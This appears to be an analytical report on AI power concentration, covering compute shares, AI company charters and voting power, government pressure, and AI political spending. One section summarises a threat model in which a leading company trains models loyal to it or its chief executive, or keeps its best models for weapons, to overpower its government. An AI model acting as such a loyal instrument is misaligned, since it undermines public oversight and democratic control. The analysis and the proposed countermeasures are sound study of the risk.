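| 3.5-fold a year (half the growth advantage) | 29% | 43% |
| Fourfold for two years, then threefold | 36% | 36% |

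Halving the growth advantage roughly halves the final share. If the advantage disappears after two years, the developers keep what they have gained but never reach 40%. The original assumption can't hold for long, because it would give the two companies more than 100% of the world's compute in under six years.

Well before then, it would require nearly everyone else to stop expanding. All other users' compute could still grow 2.75-fold in the first year, but only 1.3-fold in the fifth. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and every government would have to accept this slowdown or be unable to prevent it.

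OpenAI's plans point to slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the company expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. With the same gains from better chips as before, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only a ninth faster than a world total that triples. If both developers grew at that rate, they would have 34% of the world total after five years.

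Money also limits how fast the leaders can grow. Once they have most of the available compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require total capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion by 2030, about 8% of the world's current output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

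The illustration is best read as showing what a temporary growth advantage can do. It supports the claim that two companies could come to use a third or more of the world's AI compute within a few years, but it supports a share of 80% much less strongly. Even an 80% share wouldn't put one group of people in charge, because the two companies compete with each other.

### Could the leader get past its own government?

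80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates how far any company is from ruling the world by noting that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Cotra's argument that a company could still overpower nations doesn't depend on market share. Cotra expects countries to need AI to defend themselves against other AI, in areas such as cybersecurity, fraud and drone warfare. If AI research then accelerates sharply, the leading company could soon have systems so far ahead that no other AI can check them, and the police and the army would depend on that company. If it had trained its models to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, it could use that dependence against the government. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

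Cotra presents this as plausible if progress is fast enough, but gives no overall probability. In an estimate that the research organisation Forethought published in November 2026, nonplus gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys whoever controls it. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this estimate contributes only about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability of such control.

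The estimate comes partly from a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, so the model can make the author's judgements consistent without making them accurate. Small differences in the inputs can change the result substantially. A route with three necessary steps has a 12.5% chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, and 21.6% if each has a 60% chance. The author gives wide ranges for this reason, and the ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total.

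The two most likely routes both involve a head of government. Either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. A company leader acting alone would have to get past the government, while a head of government already commands many of its powers. Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about the head of a lab or a head of state, according to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*.

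Cotra and nonplus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cotra describes what a company could do if its lead became overwhelming, and nonplus asks how likely the government would be to let it get that far. The main question is whether officials would notice and act in time. In the example of a tenfold speed-up, officials would have three months before a rival reached the leader's current position, while the leader made years of progress. If the government's security already depended on the company's AI, the government might no longer have the means to intervene that nonplus counts on.

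To address this, Cotra proposes that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company has exclusive access to its best system. Governments could also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking compliance. Cotra is less enthusiastic about keeping several companies level, because a closer race leaves less time to make the systems safe. Linch, a commenter on the essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company takeover. In that case, the executive branch would gain the power to decide how the company's models behave, even though the company's share of compute and revenue might not change.

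### Who buys the wreckage after a bust

A crash could end the growth that these forecasts assume. The railroads are the usual precedent. According to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026), the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 wiped out more than a hundred railroads and set off a five-year depression. Wheeler warns that a similar bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. His warning is most convincing for companies with profitable older businesses. When lenders and investors withdraw, Google can still pay its bills from advertising, while a developer that relies on new capital may have to sell itself. The buyer's market share would then jump without any improvement in its models.

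*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares AI with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid too much optical fibre. Investors in AI infrastructure could suffer huge losses, and buyers from outside the industry, such as utilities and infrastructure funds, might pick up the assets cheaply. If those new owners rented computing to anyone who could pay, a crash would make it easier to start an AI company.

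Wheeler's largest firms may also have less money for acquisitions than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, although they could free up cash quickly by building less.

Nandlall's comparison suits buildings and power connections better than chips. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, but a chip loses much of its value as newer ones do the same work for less money. The comparison also doesn't extend easily to AI developers. A utility could run a data centre but is unlikely to buy a research laboratory and its models. A crash could therefore spread ownership of infrastructure more widely while leaving fewer companies at the frontier.

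In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for government rescues, which would keep the largest companies in place at public expense. But refusing a rescue could also help a dominant firm if no other firm could buy the failed company. Regulators could block that purchase, but they would then need another buyer or a way to keep the failed company running.

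## Charters and contracts: who has the right to decide

The buyer of a failed company usually gains control of it because each share comes with a vote. Several AI companies have charters that separate shares from votes. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock but have no vote on general matters. Anthropic's seven founders together own less than half as much but hold a majority of the votes on those matters. A trust with no claim on the profits elects most of the directors. To find out who can make a decision, one has to read the charter and the contracts, because a list of shareholders only shows who will receive the profits.

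### One share with most of the votes

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. The details in the table come from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
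| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees | Nothing significant | Certain specified protections |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that a fund Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company. At that ratio, each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake before the offering slightly higher, at about 2%.

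The founders could keep their majority after parting with nearly all of this stock, because a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how to vote the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic can also issue as many new Class A shares as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Class N shares become Class A when a business partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell votes that it can't cast itself. But while the Class F share exists, those votes would count only within the remaining 49.9%.

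### How often a vote changes the result

A voter can hold a large share of the votes and still be unable to change any result. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf studied the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A measure needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members could pass one, but no group with only one of those three could reach 58. The member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could therefore never change a result.

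The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's switch changes the result. It counts every way in which the other voters could split between yes and no, and asks in how many of those cases this voter decides the outcome:

Banzhaf index = cases in which the voter decides ÷ 2^(n − 1)

Here n is the number of voters. In Nassau County, each of the three largest members decided the outcome in 16 of 32 cases, for an index of 0.5, and the others scored 0.

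In Anthropic's general vote, the founders' share is enough to win even if all other holders vote against it. It therefore scores 1, and all other holders score 0 however many shares they own. A founders' share with 100% of the votes would be no more powerful, at least on questions that a simple majority settles.

That score belongs to the share as a whole. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. One founder's vote is decisive only when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they can vote. Each founder therefore has an index of about 0.31, and no founder, including the chief executive, can vote the share alone.

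The first departure could give public shareholders a say. The six remaining founders could split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and if they can't form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The other shareholders would then decide the outcome. An even split occurs in 20 of the 64 ways that six people can vote, or 31%. The real chance is probably much lower, because the index treats every combination as equally likely and people who founded a company together tend to agree.

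### Why the founders don't choose the board

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four and can remove them. If the trust's directors always voted together, they would win every board vote, even when the founders' three directors opposed them. If each group is counted as a single voter, the trust would score 1 on the Banzhaf index and the founders 0, the reverse of their positions in the general vote.

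The trust has full freedom over only three of its four board seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) ("Anthropic on the eve of its listing"), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch's account of the prospectus, describes the rule for the fourth, held by a "designated" director. If the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without cause, Anthropic's employees vote on the question. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported plans for special employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

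In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for the one seat, but the committee must first object, and the trust elects most of the board that the committee belongs to. Most of the employees who vote must then side against the trust. Even then, rejecting the trust's candidate would not by itself give the seat to someone the founders prefer.

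An empty seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter in force shortly before the offering, which gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote on the board. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. On a full board of seven, each director has an index of 0.31. On a board of six with the tie-breaking rule, the chief executive's vote settles the outcome in 20 of the 32 ways the other five directors can vote, for an index of 0.63, and every other director scores 0.25. If the new charter keeps this rule, one vacancy doubles the voting power of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

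The offering shifted control of one board seat. Under the earlier charter, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The founders' share now decides all three elections. Anthropic's early investors gave up the right to choose a director, while the trust kept its right to choose four.

The trustees can choose directors, but according to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The directors supervise the executives, who decide how to build, price and release the models. When Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked the legal scholar Kevin Frazier who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule that sends such a decision to the board.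 In practice, the executives probably decide unless the directors step in. The two most senior executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also founders and directors. To stop a release the executives want, the trust would need directors willing to overrule or replace those executives.

### OpenAI's foundation and three companies with powerful founders

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it, and Microsoft received about 27% in the restructuring. These near-equal stakes give very different rights. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director, so the foundation's Banzhaf index on that question is 1 and Microsoft's is 0.

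The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough. The committee must therefore choose to use its veto, and doing so would mean contradicting the chief executive.

The foundation's independence depends on who sits on its board. Many of its directors are also directors of the company, so removing the company's board would largely mean removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for such people not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's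 board meetings without a vote.

Meta and Alphabet use an older method, in which founders hold shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction p of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction of the votes is:

10p ÷ (1 + 9p)

This exceeds one half when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta, which gives 61% by this formula, about the same as the voting power reported in Meta's 2025 proxy statement. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had about 52% of the votes at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. Neither had a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's stock and 79% of its votes, according to regulatory filings from before the company bought xAI.

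Zuckerberg's voting majority gives him more control than Anthropic's founders get from theirs, because Meta's shareholders elect the whole board. A shareholder who can replace every director can eventually replace the management and change the strategy. The two majorities are only 11 points apart, but Anthropic's founders can't elect most of their company's board, so comparing voting percentages alone would understate the difference in control.

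Such arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. An investor's share of the votes is therefore less likely to match their share of ownership than it was for most of that period.

### A board that used its power and lost

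On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the right to do this. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reinstated Altman within four days of dismissing him. Most of the directors behind the dismissal left.

This is unusually good evidence of influence in Dahl's sense, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. The board had announced its decision, and it is hard to believe that it would have reinstated Altman that week without the revolt. The employees had no formal right to choose the chief executive, but they could take away most of the company's value by leaving, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the evidence doesn't show how much each group contributed.

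The episode is weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a company on safety grounds. Fortune says that safety concerns reportedly played a part in the dismissal, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Employees might respond differently if directors could point to a specific danger.

Anthropic's charter gives employees a formal version of this power, but only over one seat and only after the nominating committee objects. They could still threaten to leave over anything else. Dismissing Dario Amodei would take a majority of directors and probably also a workforce willing to stay afterwards. The trust can appoint that majority.

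### What suppliers can withhold

According to Zinner, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of TSMC bought Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. That stock carries no general voting rights, so any influence these companies have must come from their contracts, including the conditions they set on financing.

The share sale reduced this leverage. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion with conditions, and it paid $10 billion of that by buying stock. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid $2.5 billion at the closing. Suppliers can no longer withhold that $12.5 billion, but the rest is still conditional.

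SpaceX, which was not one of the seven buyers, can end Anthropic's computing leases at short notice. That right may give it more power over Anthropic's work in early 2027 than any of the buyers has. If chips become plentiful, SpaceX will have much less power under the same contract.

### Orders, requests and court rulings

Governments can restrict what a company sells, refuse to buy from it, or make their approval conditional. Their disputes with developers show that these powers also have limits.

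According to an anonymous blog post, *the trust*, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms against using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the department's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

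The sanctions failed to make Anthropic change the disputed terms, which was apparently their aim. The court's ruling limited one way the government could punish a supplier, but it did not give Anthropic a right to government contracts. The government controlled its own purchases throughout, and the department could still choose a developer whose terms it preferred.

In California the government got more of what it wanted. OpenAI needed the state attorney general not to object to its restructuring, and a memorandum between the two sets out the foundation's powers over directors and model releases. Aprill considers the settlement better than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Those proposals suggest roughly what might have happened without the pressure, so the change is good evidence that outsiders influenced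 OpenAI, though other critics may deserve some of the credit along with the attorney general.

The latest case is harder to interpret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they replied with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

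So the agency did not get a public commitment to stop. Its request may have led to some of the restrictions, or the companies may have already planned them. An account of their plans from before the request would help show which. The case also shows little about what the government could compel, because the newspaper described only a request, and a company that declines a request may still obey an order.

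### How each right can end

Anthropic's founders can lose their majority only in a few ways. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, so five departures would be enough to end it. 凤凰网 adds that the founders can choose to give it up ten years after the offering. Public shareholders can't vote it away, and neither a fall in Anthropic's market share nor a new issue of stock affects it.

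Ten-vote shares normally become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, so Zuckerberg's control of Meta depends on keeping a large amount of stock. Meta's charter sets no expiry date for the extra votes, so he could stay in control for decades. But unlike Anthropic's founders, he couldn't give away 98% of his shares and keep his voting majority.

The trust's right to elect directors is the hardest of these to remove, and it has no expiry date. It can end if 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes support ending it, or if the trust withdraws with the board's approval. Holders of just over 15% of those votes could therefore block a shareholder vote to end it. This partly answers an older objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. loops reported in October that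 the agreement governing the trust was still not public, so outsiders can't rule out another way of changing it.

If the founders' share lapses, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. A more cautious reading is that the trust would keep the formal majority it has now, but would no longer face founders who also have the staff's loyalty.

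The trust's right to elect four directors could survive for fifty years while its membership changes and its trustees come to want something the founders would have opposed. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers them better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and notes that the founders helped to select the first trustees.

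Fortune's comparison with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an entrenched board can harm a company's owner. Unilever, which owned the brand, couldn't easily remove the brand's independent directors. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in a dispute involving that board. Protection from removal let the directors act against Unilever's interests, but it also gives an owner a strong reason to look for a way around them.

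Contracts with suppliers are much easier to end or renegotiate. Sanctions can be short-lived too, as the August ruling showed. The power to make law lasts longer than either. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its founders' share and its trust's share depend on Delaware law for their force. A government that changed corporate law, or placed frontier models under direct public control, could override both without buying any shares.

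## Records of giving: philanthropy and political money

Donors can pay for research on AI's risks, for lobbyists and for campaigns to elect lawmakers, though they can't rewrite a company's charter. AI companies' founders and investors supply much of this money. Press reports often give one large total, which may combine money promised, money held by a charity and money already received by the final recipient. In the United States, each of these kinds of money leaves a different record.

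| Kind of money | Where it appears | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The donor's own statement | When the donor will pay, to whom, and whether anyone could enforce it |
| Endowment | A charity's annual tax return | Any change in value since the end of the tax year |
| Grants paid | The same return, with recipients' names | The donor behind a grant from a donor-advised fund |
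| Lobbying costs | Quarterly reports to Congress | Which officials the lobbyists met |
| Campaign spending | Reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | The original donors, if the money passes through a non-profit that keeps them secret |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Someone who puts shares into one has made a donation for tax purposes, even if the account makes no grants for years.

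Lobbying spending can be small compared with campaign donations. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, about 7% of what the investor Marc Andreessen gave to one campaign network for the 2026 midterm elections.

### An endowment made of one company's shares

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's commercial business, is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times on the foundation's tax return for 2025. The foundation began that year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year.

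Those grants equal 0.025% of the year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation's stake took its present form only in the October restructuring. But no rule requires the foundation to raise that ratio quickly. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation.

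The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown a lot in 2026. A Chinese report on the same tax return, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes the largest US charity by assets, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025"), adds that the foundation approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million in support for scientific datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local non-profits that will share $50 million. Neither programme pays for AI safety research, which the foundation funds through a separate programme it calls AI resilience. Its total giving therefore overstates what it spends on AI's risks.

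The endowment's value can change far more than the foundation's grants do. The tax return implies that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion. By September 2026 its valuation was close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). If the foundation still had 26%, its equity would have gained around $120 billion without any of it going to charities. The foundation can spend that gain only by selling shares or borrowing against them, and a very large sale would probably lower the share price.

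Pledges of shares have the same problem:

value of pledge = fraction promised × number of shares × price per share

Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The seven co-founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic also has a public benefit fund, probably the one that Lichtenberg says holds 846.8 million shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

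| Holding | At $83 | At $88.91 | If the price halves to $41.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the founders' shares | $112 billion | $119 billion | $56 billion |
| The 846.8-million-share fund | $70 billion | $75 billion | $35 billion |

The founders' pledge gained almost $8 billion between the first two columns, nearly 200 times everything the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025. If Anthropic's share price follows a random walk with typical swings of 40% a year and a middle forecast of no change, the 95% range after five years runs from about a sixth of today's price to about six times it. The founders' pledge would then be worth between $19 billion and $650 billion. Any plan for a research field based on the $112 billion figure therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's share price.

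The founders would also keep control of the general shareholder vote if they fulfilled the pledge. They would lose the votes attached to the ordinary shares they gave away, but the special share they hold together would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

### What a research funder can steer

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known funder of AI safety work outside the companies. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes, which also include global health and farm animal welfare. A more useful figure for AI safety is the roughly $40 million it planned to spend over five months when it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research in February 2025.

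A list like that can shape a field. A university group that needs a grant will read the 21 areas before it decides what to propose, and some ideas will never become proposals because they aren't on the list. The funder's share of all grants gives a rough idea of how easily a researcher could find the money elsewhere, but it depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a funder pays $60 million of the $100 million in grants to outside researchers. Its share of grants is 60%, but if developers spend another $400 million on their own safety teams, its share of all safety research spending is 12%.

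Even 60% wouldn't show how far the funder had changed anyone's research, because some recipients would have done the same work with other money. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health to study how readily medical researchers change topics. He found that they needed a substantial amount of expected funding to shift even slightly towards a different topic. AI safety researchers may move more easily because their field is younger. One could test this by comparing what applicants worked on after narrowly winning a grant with what similar applicants did after narrowly missing one.

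A funder's share of grants shows almost nothing about its influence over developers' decisions. A grant can pay for a study that finds a dangerous behaviour in a model, and the developer can still release the model. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, of $30 million over three years, did come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the extra money. The seat gave Karnofsky a vote that no amount of research grants would have provided. He left the board in 2021, and a funder's share of grants in 2026 doesn't reflect that he ever held the seat.

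### Two networks in one election

Most of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and leading figures in the industry to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The first total includes gifts whether or not the groups ever spend them on a race.

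The money also comes from two camps that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future favours light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. The two networks' combined "AI money" is a large figure, but much of it funded opposing sides of the debate over regulation.

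The total a political group announces can far exceed what it spends, as Leading the Future shows. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, yet Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put its spending at only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, with over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, which may explain some of the gap, and running costs may explain more of it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's investigation, which found that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. When an FEC report lists only such a corporation, readers can't tell from it who finally got the money.

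The results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
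| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, $0.6 million against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, about $1 million for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

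The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had failed and the pro-safety groups had won major victories. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry money less as a result, and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

The results count against the simple belief that the side with more money gets its candidate, since the larger spender lost in New York. But they are weak evidence about how much the money changed. By Hashim's own count, Leading the Future took part in only one competitive general-election race, and we can't tell from one defeat whether the money did nothing or narrowed the margin by, say, three points. Sledge found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, so there was little to measure.

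Democrats also won almost everywhere. Stan notes that most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), a scorecard based on FEC filings, shows the same pattern among much bigger spenders. All $281.5 million from WinSenate, a Democratic group, went to the winning side, compared with 3% of the $345.1 million from the Republican SLF PAC. The national swing surely explains more of this difference than the two groups' skill does. Public First likewise won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it supported one.

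AI did not decide many votes for Congress. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. But voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the industry had a real problem with public opinion where its projects were on the ballot.

New York's primary is a better test than November, because both candidates were Democrats and both networks spent heavily. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, an author of an AI bill, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin point out that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told Sledge that the spending had helped to raise AI as an issue.

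### How to win 91% of races without changing any

A group can have a high success rate for reasons unrelated to its influence. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how safe they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 84 of 92 overall (91%).

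If Fairshake's money had no effect on any race, the favourites would still win their 74. If the 18 competitive races were coin tosses, Fairshake's candidates would win nine of them on average, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%. The actual total was one higher, which is very weak evidence that the money had an effect, since a fair coin gives ten or more heads in 18 tosses about 41% of the time.

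The same problem affects any simple comparison of money with results:

observed gap in win rates = effect of the money + gap that would exist without it

Donors who back likely winners make the second term large and positive. Donors who step in to help a struggling ally make it negative, so the comparison can also hide a real effect. Both kinds of giving happened in 2026. In PaidForPolitics' data, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%, but only 44% of the dollars backed winners. The count of races gives a safe, low-spending seat the same weight as Ohio's Senate contest, where crypto groups spent $64 million and lost. The most expensive races dominate the dollar figure.

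A donor may have good reason to support a candidate who would win anyway, because the winner will be in office and may remember who helped. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where it can't have expected to change many results. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", a combination that would suit a donor who wanted allies in both parties.

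### Meetings, bills and votes

Access, meaning an official's willingness to give someone time, is much easier to get than a vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested it in an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The attendees would be local members of the group who had all given to political campaigns. In 64 of the requests, chosen at random, the group described them as donors. In the other 127, it called them constituents and didn't mention the donations.

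The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of the cases where the office knew about the donations, and in 2.4% of the others. With slightly less senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Because chance decided which offices heard about the donations, the offices' existing sympathies can't explain the difference. This is as close as anyone has come to measuring both of Dahl's probabilities:

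M = 0.125 − 0.024 ≈ 0.10

The 95% interval for that difference is wide, roughly 2 to 19 percentage points, because the two percentages represent only eight and three offices. Most offices sent nobody that senior, regardless of what they knew. The experiment measured who came to the meeting but not what happened to the bill.

The evidence that contributions influence votes is much weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional voting in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect, or the effect was in the opposite direction to the one a donor would want. In their own analysis, the link between money and votes largely disappeared once they controlled for each legislator's usual position. A member who favours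 business tends to receive business money and to vote for business, and would vote that way without the money.

The review predates super PACs, from a time when a political committee could give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election. Its results may not apply to a threat to spend $8 million against someone, which is a different kind of pressure. Roll-call votes are also a late stage to look for influence, because by then party leaders have chosen the bill and a legislative committee has settled most of its contents.

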